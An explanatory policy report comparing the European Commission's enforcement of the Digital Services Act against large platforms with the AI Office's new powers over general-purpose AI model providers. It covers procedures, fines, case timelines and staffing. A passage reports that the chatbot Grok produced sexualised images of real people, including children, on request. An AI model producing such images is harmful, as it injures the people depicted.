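# European Commission enforcement of the Digital Services Act as a model for AI Office oversight of general-purpose AI

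## How does the Commission supervise large platforms and AI model providers?

The European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, mostly leaves the everyday supervision of companies to national authorities, but two recent digital laws depart from that practice. The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, governs online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines, and the Commission itself has supervised the largest of them since 2023. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in general, but one chapter deals with companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build them into many products. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to investigate and fine their providers too.

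The Commission supervises large platforms and AI model providers through one department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT). It contains both the teams that run DSA cases and the AI Office, which supervises model providers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls DSA enforcement the closest precedent for how the AI Office might use its tools. The two legal regimes are more alike in some areas than in others.

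### Why Brussels kept the largest companies for itself

Data protection law explains much of the design. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) relies on national authorities, which must cooperate on cross-border cases through a procedure called the one-stop shop. According to Christoph, this fragmented enforcement across 27 authorities and slowed it down. Critics say some of these authorities have too few resources and make inconsistent decisions.

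Under the DSA, national regulators handle most platforms, but only the Commission can enforce the extra duties of very large ones. The AI Act has a similar split. National authorities enforce most rules on AI systems, while only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

National enforcement of both the DSA and the AI Act started slowly. *Enforcing the Digital Services Act* (Car, 2024) found national DSA enforcement "still very limited" in November 2024 because member states had been late to implement the law. By then, the Commission had opened proceedings against five very large platforms. Under the AI Act, member states had until August 2025 to name a single point of contact, but Marcelin counted eight of the 27 on the Commission's list in March 2026. Central enforcement seems to start sooner, though this evidence doesn't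 prove that it works well.

### Which companies fall under each law, and what they must do

Under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022), the Commission designates a platform or search engine as "very large" once it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations in court and lost at first instance, according to *The Digital Service’s Act Main Character* (Peers, 2025).

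The AI Act has no such entry threshold. Every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has basic duties, and models with "systemic risk" carry additional ones. The European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate models below the threshold. Because the threshold is based on the computing power used in training rather than the number of users, a model can cross it before any member of the public has used it, which cannot happen to a platform.

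The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models already on the market when the duties took effect generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office therefore cannot yet enforce these duties against every model in use.

Each year, very large platforms must assess the systemic risks that their design or use creates, and then mitigate them. Those risks include the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, effects on elections and harm to minors. The platforms must also pay for an independent audit, keep a public archive of advertisements, offer a recommender system that does not rely on profiling, and give researchers access to data.

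All model providers must keep technical documentation, give information to the developers who build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. "Systemic risk" has a different meaning here than in the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, manipulation of people on a harmful scale, and damage to fundamental rights.

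Providers have some choice in how they demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents a voluntary code, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories; Meta declined to sign. According to Christoph, the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in signatories, while other companies can expect more requests for information and must explain themselves in more detail.

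The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), which amended the AI Act, describes codes like this one as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they create no presumption of conformity. It also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a binding implementing act. Signatories may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but signing does not protect a provider from a finding of breach.

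### How a platform case runs

Under the DSA, the Commission usually starts with a request for information, which it can make before opening a case. A company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be accurate. The Commission can also compel a reply by decision. In an answer to the European Parliament, the responsible commissioner also mentions orders to retain data and "regulatory dialogues" with companies (Virkkunen, 2025, *Parliamentary question*).

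If the Commission still suspects a breach, it opens formal proceedings. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission relied on the risk assessment, transparency report and replies to a request for information from X, formerly Twitter, when it opened that case. Opening proceedings does not establish a breach, but it allows the Commission to order interim measures, accept commitments or adopt a non-compliance decision. The DSA sets no deadline for any of these steps. During proceedings, officials can still request documents, interview people and inspect premises.

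The Commission next sends the company preliminary findings, which set out the suspected breach and the remedies it is considering. The company has at least 14 days to reply and can consult the Commission's file, though other parties' business secrets are protected.

The Commission can then close the case, accept commitments from the company or adopt a non-compliance decision. It can make commitments binding without finding a breach, as it did with AliExpress on several issues in June 2025. A non-compliance decision can include a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The company can ask the EU courts to annul the decision, and the courts may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

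A company fined under the DSA must still fix the problem. For breaches of the extra duties on very large platforms, it must also submit an action plan, which the Commission assesses. After its €120 million fine in December 2025, X had 60 days to explain what it would do about its misleading "blue ticks" and 90 days to submit a plan on advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. The marketplace Temu had until 28 August 2026 to submit its plan, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. The Commission can impose daily penalties on companies that do not follow through.

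### How a model case runs

Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office's preferred initial tool is what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and that it turns to formal powers where dialogue does not resolve its concerns. The Office may also get leads from whistleblowers, companies that build on a model, or the scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

The first formal power, under Article 91 of the AI Act, lets the Commission demand a provider's compliance documents and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The AI Office sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

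Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may do this to judge compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission can bring in outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

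The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedural rules for model cases, including how much access the Commission can have to a model. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Enforcement of AI models’ rules in preparation by EU Commission*, reported that officials drafted the rules "drawing on precedents". Much of the text resembles the procedure in DSA cases, but the access provisions are new. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numerical values that training produces), for access to the servers that host it, and for the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. This access may be as broad as that of the provider's own employees. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators are doing.

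Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its obligations, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The compliance clause, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, refers to the basic duties of all model providers but not to the extra duties for systemic risk. To request mitigation of a systemic risk, the Commission needs an Article 92 evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern". This could make the most important requests the slowest to prepare.

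Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments. *Article 93, EU AI Act* restricts binding commitments to providers of models with systemic risk, and to measures that address such a risk. AliExpress used binding commitments to resolve concerns under the Digital Services Act, but a provider in dispute with the AI Office over its copyright policy does not have that option.

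Article 101 lets the Commission fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for intentional or negligent breaches of the model rules, and for withholding information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a requested measure. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can open proceedings that may lead to a fine. The provider then receives preliminary findings, has at least 21 days to respond in no more than 50 pages, and can see the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' secrets redacted. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally see the unredacted file.

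The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. The five years start again if the Commission requests information or model access, issues an invitation to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. The overall limit is ten years, or longer if litigation suspends the period.

The Commission can use Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act without opening proceedings. In principle, a provider could withdraw a model at the Commission's request without a formal case being opened. The number of opened cases is a reasonable first measure of DSA activity, but it would leave out much of the AI Office's work.

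### Where the powers match and where they do not

| Power | DSA: very large platforms | AI Act: model providers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | Yes, by simple request or decision | Yes, Article 91 |
| Interviews | Yes | No express power |
| On-site inspections | Yes | No express power |
| Technical access | Databases and algorithms, with explanations | The model itself, including weights and source code |
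| Independent audit | Compulsory, every year | No legal duty |
| Interim measures | After proceedings open | Before proceedings open, under the implementing regulation |
| Binding commitments | For any suspected breach in the proceedings | Only for systemic risk |
| Removal from the market | Temporary block through a national court, as a last resort | Restriction, withdrawal or recall at the Commission's request |
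| Maximum fine for a breach | 6% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Maximum fine for misleading information | 1% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Daily penalties | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | No rate in the Act |
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days |

The missing inspection power is probably the most serious gap. Officials can learn a lot about what a model does by examining its weights, but much less about what the company knew, when it knew it, and whether anyone overruled the safety team. For that they need internal records, which the provider itself finds and hands over under Article 91.

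Each year the DSA gives the Commission an outside audit report on every very large platform, at the platform's expense. Without a compulsory audit for AI model providers, the Commission has no guaranteed equivalent. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Signatories are expected to use external evaluators under its safety chapter, with exceptions, but a provider can decline to sign.

The AI Act's chapter on models contains no article on interim measures, but Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation provides for them. It allows the Commission to act on urgent risks of serious damage, even by keeping a model off the market, on the basis of a prima facie (first-impression) finding of infringement. The articles that authorise the regulation cover arrangements for evaluations and safeguards for fining proceedings, so a provider subject to interim measures could well argue that an implementing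 act cannot create such a substantial power.

The AI Act is stronger than the DSA in two respects. An Article 92 evaluation gives the Commission deeper access than anything in the DSA. The Commission can also request the withdrawal of a model on its own authority and fine the provider for ignoring the request, whereas the DSA allows a ban only at what Peers calls "a very high threshold", with a court involved.

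A company with €100 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €6 billion for breaching the DSA and up to €3 billion for breaching the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. For giving the Commission misleading answers, it could be fined up to €1 billion under the DSA and up to €3 billion under the AI Act. The AI Act's €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

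The DSA also allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The company's average daily turnover is about €274 million, so the maximum is roughly €13.7 million a day. At that rate, a platform that defied an order for a little over seven months would owe another €3 billion. Peers reads the clumsily drafted clause as 5% of *annual* turnover per day, which would be €5 billion a day here, but the Commission uses daily turnover. The implementing regulation for models mentions periodic penalty payments in its time limits, but Article 101 sets no rate for them. If a model provider paid its fine and changed nothing, the Commission would probably need a second fining decision.

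### What the 2026 amendments added

The rules described so far apply to AI models. An AI *system* is the product people use, such as a chatbot or an image generator inside a social network. The digital omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, greatly extended the AI Office's role in supervising these systems.

The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for two categories of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model that the same provider, or another company in its corporate group, developed. The original AI Act already gave the AI Office a role when a single provider made both the model and the system. The second category, which is new, is systems that are built into a very large platform or search engine, or that themselves qualify as one. National and sectoral authorities remain responsible for some systems that would otherwise fall in the first category,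 including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

For these systems, the omnibus adds most of the enforcement powers that the model chapter lacks. Officials can enter and seal business premises, copy records and question staff. They can accept binding commitments on any suspected breach and impose daily penalties at the same 5% rate as under the DSA. Fines follow the AI Act's general scale, which reaches 7% of turnover for prohibited practices, or €7 billion for the company above. The AI Office can now enforce mainly those prohibitions and the transparency rules, because the omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Since 2 December 2026, the prohibitions have also covered systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

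As a result, if a developer runs a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office can inspect the developer's offices over a suspected breach by the chatbot but not over a suspected breach of the model rules. The omnibus limits the use of information from a system investigation to the purposes of the AI Act. On its face, that would allow the Office to reuse the information in a model case, though no court has ruled on the point.

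The Commission first examines an AI system inside a very large platform through the platform's DSA risk assessment, mitigation and audit, and the DSA teams may ask the AI Office for its opinion. But the omnibus recitals allow officials to use information gathered under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. Without that agreement, two teams in DG CNECT could investigate the same chatbot and be unable to use each other's evidence.

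Cases about AI systems will have procedural rules separate from the July regulation on models. The Commission published a draft on 12 October 2026, took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the text before the end of the year. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a scheme close to the one for models, with file access through outside advisers and a five-year limit on fining that six kinds of investigative step can restart, up to ten years. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, broadly supported the draft. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) asked for equal procedural treatment on time limits and stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information.

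## What have the platform cases achieved, and how long did they take?

The DSA's extra duties began to apply to the first designated platforms at the end of August 2023. On 12 October, days after Hamas's attack on Israel, the Commission sent X a request for information about illegal content and disinformation, and it sent requests to Meta and TikTok a week later. It opened its first formal proceedings, against X, on 18 December. Since then it has fined three companies a total of €870 million and made several sets of commitments binding, but some of its oldest cases remain open.

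The table shows when the Commission announced each step in the main cases, except the later investigation of X's chatbot Grok. For open cases, the last column gives the number of months up to 6 December 2026.

| Company and issue | Opened | Preliminary findings | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: blue ticks, advertising archive, data for researchers | 18 Dec 2023 | 12 Jul 2024 | €120 million fine, 5 Dec 2025 | 24 |
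| TikTok: advertising archive | 19 Feb 2024 | 15 May 2025 | Commitments, 5 Dec 2025 | 22 |
| TikTok: "For You" feed | 19 Feb 2024 | 6 Nov 2026 | Open | 34 so far |
| AliExpress: complaints, transparency and other issues | 14 Mar 2024 | None | Commitments, 18 Jun 2025 | 15 |
| AliExpress: illegal products | 14 Mar 2024 | 18 Jun 2025 | €550 million fine, 20 Jul 2026 | 28 |
| TikTok Lite: rewards for watching | 22 Apr 2024 | None | Commitments, 5 Aug 2024 | 3.5 |
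| Meta: reporting and complaint tools | 30 Apr 2024 | 24 Oct 2025 | Commitments, 30 Nov 2026 | 31 |
| Meta: scam advertisements | 30 Apr 2024 | 3 Dec 2026 | Open | 31 so far |
| Temu: risk assessment | 31 Oct 2024 | 28 Jul 2025 | €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 | 19 |
| Temu: risk mitigation | 31 Oct 2024 | 17 Nov 2026 | Open | 25 so far |

The three fines took just under two years on average. Some companies appear more than once because the Commission can split a case and finish the parts at different times. When it fined X in December 2025, for example, it was still investigating illegal content and information manipulation on the platform, which were part of the same case it had opened two years earlier.

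### The X decision

The 183-page decision against X shows in unusual detail how the Commission builds a case. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) goes through the decision's three findings.

The Commission concluded that the design of X's blue tick deceived users. Twitter had used the tick to mark accounts whose identity it had checked. X sold it to subscribers, including anonymous ones, but kept the design and the word "verified". The Commission calculated that X's human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application. Users had to get through three clicks, a pop-up and a separate help page to find out what the tick now meant. Subscribers also got more prominent replies, and the more expensive plans gave a bigger boost.

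X's advertising archive was hard to search and incomplete. Users had to select one member state, one advertiser and a period, so they could not find campaigns they did not already know about. Even an empty report took 3 minutes and 20 seconds to arrive, because the tool waited for the browser to make exactly 100 two-second checks. A French research institute compared the archive with advertisements that a sample of French users had seen in 2023 and 2024, and found only 58% of them there. The Commission's own research supported this finding.

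X also obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data. Between August and November 2023, they could pay up to $5,000 for commercial access or write to an email address that X had not publicised. X approved no applications before 26 January 2024, and by May it had rejected 95.8% of applications. It rejected some applicants only because they were based outside the EU, even though they planned to study risks inside it.

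An outsider could have gathered much of this evidence with a web browser. The Commission also used X's replies to requests for information, independent studies and interviews with experts, but it called the alleged infringements "self-explanatory". Fabbri suggests that the Commission may need other investigative tools for harder questions, such as whether TikTok's feed is addictive.

The Commission addressed the decision to X's Irish company, two holding companies above it and Elon Musk personally. In competition law, a company and those who control it can form a single economic unit, and the Commission applied the same idea here. This makes the owners answerable along with the subsidiary, and it may also increase the turnover used to calculate the maximum fine. In setting the amount, the Commission cited the nature of the infringements, their gravity in terms of affected EU users, and their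 duration. It did not announce a formula, so outsiders cannot easily tell why the fine was €120 million.

The Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives made the decision public at the end of January 2026. The Commission had not published the text and did not comment on the release. The DSA requires the Commission to publish the main content of such decisions, but sets no deadline and allows it to protect confidential information. According to Fabbri, the Commission also presumes that the evidence it collects, including its own requests for information, should stay secret.

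X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026. It alleged a superficial investigation, serious procedural errors and breaches of its rights of defence. The case is the court's first opportunity to rule on a DSA fine.

### Two marketplaces and their action plans

The Commission's second fine was for a poor risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping rather than evidence from its own marketplace. It also neglected how recommendations and paid influencers could spread illegal products.

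The Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products from Temu to show what the company had missed. A "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limits or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities also showed high rates of non-compliance.

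Unlike the investigation, the steps after a decision like this one have deadlines. Temu had until 28 August to submit its action plan. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had a month from submission to give an opinion, and the Commission then had another month to decide. It accepted the plan on 26 October, on schedule.

The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes the plan's five measures. Temu will analyse risks specific to its platform, use "reliable metrics" to check whether its safeguards work, assess the limits of its moderation, examine its recommender systems, and look at how sellers manipulate its features to promote illegal goods. It has four months to produce an interim risk assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026, which puts the deadline in late February 2027,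 about 28 months after the Commission opened the case.

All five measures mainly concern understanding the risk. The Commission began addressing the safeguards themselves on 17 November, three weeks after it accepted the plan. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* lists ineffective product checks, weak content moderation and an ineffective system of sanctions.

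The Commission dealt with assessment and mitigation in a single decision on AliExpress. Stan (2026) reports in *AliExpress fine* that the marketplace judged its moderation by a single metric that made the results look better than they were. AliExpress's own tests showed that counterfeit clothes, unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics stayed online for weeks after someone flagged them. Sellers put products in the wrong category to avoid stricter checks, and AliExpress did not enforce its penalties against them.

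The resulting €550 million fine is the largest under the DSA so far. It is about 0.5% of the €120 billion turnover that Eunews (2026) reports for AliExpress's parent company, Alibaba, and roughly a thirteenth of the maximum if the 6% ceiling applies to the whole group. The Commission treated the novelty of the DSA as a mitigating circumstance, but later offenders will find that argument harder to use.

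AliExpress called the fine "disproportionate" and said it was considering its options (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The company had until 20 October to submit its own action plan. If the timetable that applied to Temu also applies here, the Commission's decision on the plan would be due around 20 December 2026.

### Grok, a generative model inside a platform

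Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, another of Musk's companies, is available within X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked it to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that put the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

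The Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2026 to examine whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok's features to the platform. X had restricted image editing earlier that month, under pressure from authorities in several countries. The case was still open in early December, more than ten months later.

The DSA has no rules on how a company should train or test a model. It applies to Grok because Grok operates inside a very large platform, and the suspected breach is in how X handled the risks. X left Grok out of all three of its annual risk assessment reports. After examining the corporate and technical links between the two services, Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X should have assessed. If the Commission accepts X's narrower reading of what the platform includes, platforms could leave other built-in AI products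 out of their assessments too.

X also poorly assessed a risk that its reports did cover. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and judged its controls adequate. Vergnolle also points to internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

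### Why some cases moved faster

The fastest case concerned the rewards programme in TikTok Lite, an app TikTok had just launched in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching and liking videos and could exchange them for rewards such as vouchers. TikTok had not assessed the risks before the launch. When the Commission opened proceedings in April 2024, it threatened to suspend the programme, and TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. In August the company made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently. Giving up one new feature in two countries was probably a small loss for TikTok compared with changing its main feed.

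Settling a case does not necessarily make it fast. The Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on its advertising archive on the same day it fined X. TikTok's case had taken 22 months and X's had taken 24. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* announced binding commitments on reporting tools and complaints 31 months after the case opened, and Meta has another four months to carry them out. All three fines came less than 31 months after their cases opened.

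The type of duty seems to matter more. An official can show that an advertising archive lacks a search field by trying to use it. In a case about risk mitigation, the Commission must establish how serious the risk is, what the platform did about it, and why those measures were not "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and the company can dispute each of these points.

Temu gives the cleanest comparison because both sets of findings concern the same company and products. The Commission took 9 months to reach preliminary findings on Temu's risk assessment and almost 25 on its mitigation measures. The findings on X's ticks, archive and data access took 7 months, while those on TikTok's feed took almost 33. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed can draw users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation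 or body image. Officials need evidence about the recommender system and its effects on vulnerable people to prove that, which is much harder to get than a screenshot.

Even cases about specific features can be slow. The Commission took 15 months to issue preliminary findings on TikTok's advertising archive and 18 months on Meta's reporting tools. A narrow duty makes a quick case possible, but the Commission still has to give it priority.

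The Commission took almost 17 months to get from preliminary findings to a fine for X, compared with 10 for Temu and 13 for AliExpress. Contesting a case may lengthen this stage, but all three companies disputed at least part of the Commission's case, and X's fine was the first under the DSA, so the difference may have other causes.

### Have the platforms changed?

The clearest changes concern specific features, and anyone can test whether these work once the companies have changed them. TikTok has withdrawn TikTok Lite's rewards from the EU and made binding commitments to improve its advertising archive. Meta must make its reporting and complaint tools easier to use by the end of March 2027. According to Eunews, the Commission had approved X's action plan by mid-July 2026. X had begun its court challenge only months earlier.

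Platforms show less sign of change in how they manage broad risks. The latest preliminary findings against Meta concern scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, including AI-generated ones in which public figures appear to recommend investments. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports millions of advertisements with billions of impressions in the EU, and a risk that stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. If that is right, Meta identified the problem every year and failed to fix it, even with a formal case open from April 2024. X was also already under investigation when it left Grok out of its risk reports.

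Better paperwork is also easier to verify than a fall in harm. The Commission gave no exact failure rate for the chargers when it announced the Temu fine, so the public has no baseline for later tests. The metrics in Temu's action plan could help, but Temu will choose and collect them, at least at first. Repeating the Commission's independent test purchases would be a better check.

Even when a platform changes, the DSA may not be the reason. In November 2026, Temu promised to end fake discounts, misleading pressure messages and games that users had to play before they could shop. Those promises followed a separate consumer law action led by Belgium, Germany and Ireland (European Commission, *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules*, 2026). That action also took two years, so the slow pace is not unique to the DSA.

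Private litigation can also enforce the DSA. Fabbri describes a Dutch case in which the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over a single duty, to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The court ordered Meta to change its interfaces, and Meta introduced a new one for Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands without a Commission decision or a fine.

### Is the Commission too slow and too secretive?

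Grok is the clearest argument for faster enforcement. Users could produce thousands of abusive images within weeks, while the Commission's investigation has lasted most of a year. Vergnolle argues that if regulators cannot enforce the DSA effectively against child sexual abuse material, which is plainly illegal, they will struggle with disinformation or addictive design. Delay also lets a platform keep profiting from a feature while officials study it.

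In the Commission's defence, its first decisions have to survive in court. Courts have not yet settled what many of the DSA's duties require, and an early defeat could weaken every case that relies on the same interpretation. Procedural mistakes can also overturn a decision. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions setting supervisory fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong type of legal act.

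This defence partly explains the long gap between preliminary findings and a fine. It is less convincing for the 31 months the Commission took to issue preliminary findings on Meta's scam advertisements, because those findings are provisional and do not yet have to hold up in court. The Commission can also order interim measures in urgent cases, and the threat of them was enough to stop TikTok's rewards programme.

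The need to win in court does not justify much of the secrecy. Fabbri argues that outside researchers could in principle have reproduced most of the findings against X, so publishing them would have revealed few business secrets. He traces the secrecy to the Commission's habits in competition cases. His argument applies less well to AliExpress, where the Commission relied partly on details of internal tests and staffing, but officials could remove these before publication. Other platforms need to read the reasoning to correct similar faults before the Commission opens a case against them.

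## Does the Commission have the staff, money and independence for the task?

The team that handled the slow platform cases was larger and more experienced than the AI Office's. Christoph notes that the DSA officials had years of experience in competition enforcement. The AI Office is starting its first cases with fewer people and no income from the companies it supervises, and it is also responsible for promoting European AI.

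### How many people supervise each sector?

By early 2025, more than 100 Commission staff worked on DSA enforcement, supervising about 25 designated services. They could get technical help from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a research group in Seville that the Commission opened in April 2023 to study how recommender systems and other algorithms work.

The AI Office as a whole is about the same size. The original plan was for more than 140 staff, according to the law firm Soulier Avocats. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the total at more than 125 in autumn 2025, with another 35 due by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. By mid-2026 the figure was "more than 140", according to a parliamentary reply from the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members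 of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Office had reached its originally planned size but had probably missed its later target.

The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, two of which work on enforcement. The Regulation and Compliance unit handles investigations and sanctions, and the AI Safety unit evaluates the most capable models. Together they had 71 people at the start of August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The other four units deal with matters such as robotics, innovation policy and AI in health.

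Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in late July that the safety unit had 36 staff, while Virkkunen said in her reply that it had "over 40", most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code of Practice. If the AI Office supervised only those companies, its two enforcement units would have about 2.6 people per company, and the safety unit alone would have about 1.3. The DSA team had at least four people per designated service in early 2025.

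These ratios are rough. Some companies run several designated services, so the DSA team has more people per company than per service. The AI Office must also supervise providers that did not sign, such as Meta, and the 71 people have work other than model supervision. The ratios don't account for the difficulty of the work, and testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack takes specialists and computing power. They also leave out the compulsory audits, which give the DSA team outside help that the AI Office lacks.

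The scientific panel and other outside experts make up for some of this. But the panel had only recently held its first meeting when the Office's powers began, and national authorities can ask for its advice too, as Marcelin notes. Christoph thinks independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models are even scarcer than the Office's own staff.

The department can turn to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, for cyber risks. Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model in 2026, before the AI Office could demand access.

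### How many would be enough?

The think tank Pour Demain concluded that the AI Office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate for its enforcement work. According to Christoph, it recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In September, the Czech site AI Founders reported in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter. The site expects a team of 36 to enforce the rules selectively and in response to complaints.

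Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 more positions in the two enforcement units during 2027. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people. They would then need another 49 by 2030 to reach 160, and more if some staff work on AI systems instead of models.

The AI Office's new staff may add little to its supervision of general-purpose AI models. In slides reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission estimated that it needed 53 full-time posts to supervise the AI systems that the digital omnibus would assign to it. It planned to fill 15 by moving existing staff, leaving 38 new posts. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July 2026 that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people. The match suggests that the expansion was sized for the extra work on AI systems.

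The Commission estimated that member states would together need 117 full-time posts to do the same work on AI systems. If so, central supervision saves staff overall but leaves a small office responsible for work that 27 countries would otherwise share.

According to Transformer, the German conservative MEP Axel Voss argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units should have at least 200 people, more than Pour Demain wants. Both figures depend on how much testing the AI Office does itself. An office that mainly reads companies' safety reports could manage with fewer people than one that regularly evaluates models, but it would have to trust the companies' own tests.

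### Why hiring is difficult

The AI Office advertised salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, according to Transformer. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told the publication that rigid pay scales leave the Commission little room to compete.

Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that Europe has few people with the right skills, and that many of them move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

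The AI Office's search for a lead scientific adviser shows how long hiring can take. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. By August 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. The Office therefore spent much of its preparation for enforcement without the adviser, whose job is to evaluate general-purpose models.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has grown faster. In an op-ed for the European Business Review, Voss wrote that the institute had more than 150 staff, five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight, although it had no law to implement. By August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It can pay more than ordinary civil service rates and can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. At least two people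 left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

The comparison with the UK institute is a little unfair to the Commission, because the institute does not have to write legal decisions that can withstand a court challenge. The institute is more useful as a guide to what the safety unit could become if the Commission relaxed its hiring rules. Even under the present rules, the Office has attracted some strong researchers, including Jan Brauner from Oxford, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. The Office's legal powers, which the institute lacks, may have attracted them.

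### Platforms pay for their supervision, but model providers do not

The DSA makes very large platforms and search engines pay an annual supervisory fee. The Commission estimates what its DSA supervision will cost and divides the sum among the designated services in proportion to their average monthly users in the EU. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year. A company with a profit of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million, and a company with a loss would pay nothing.

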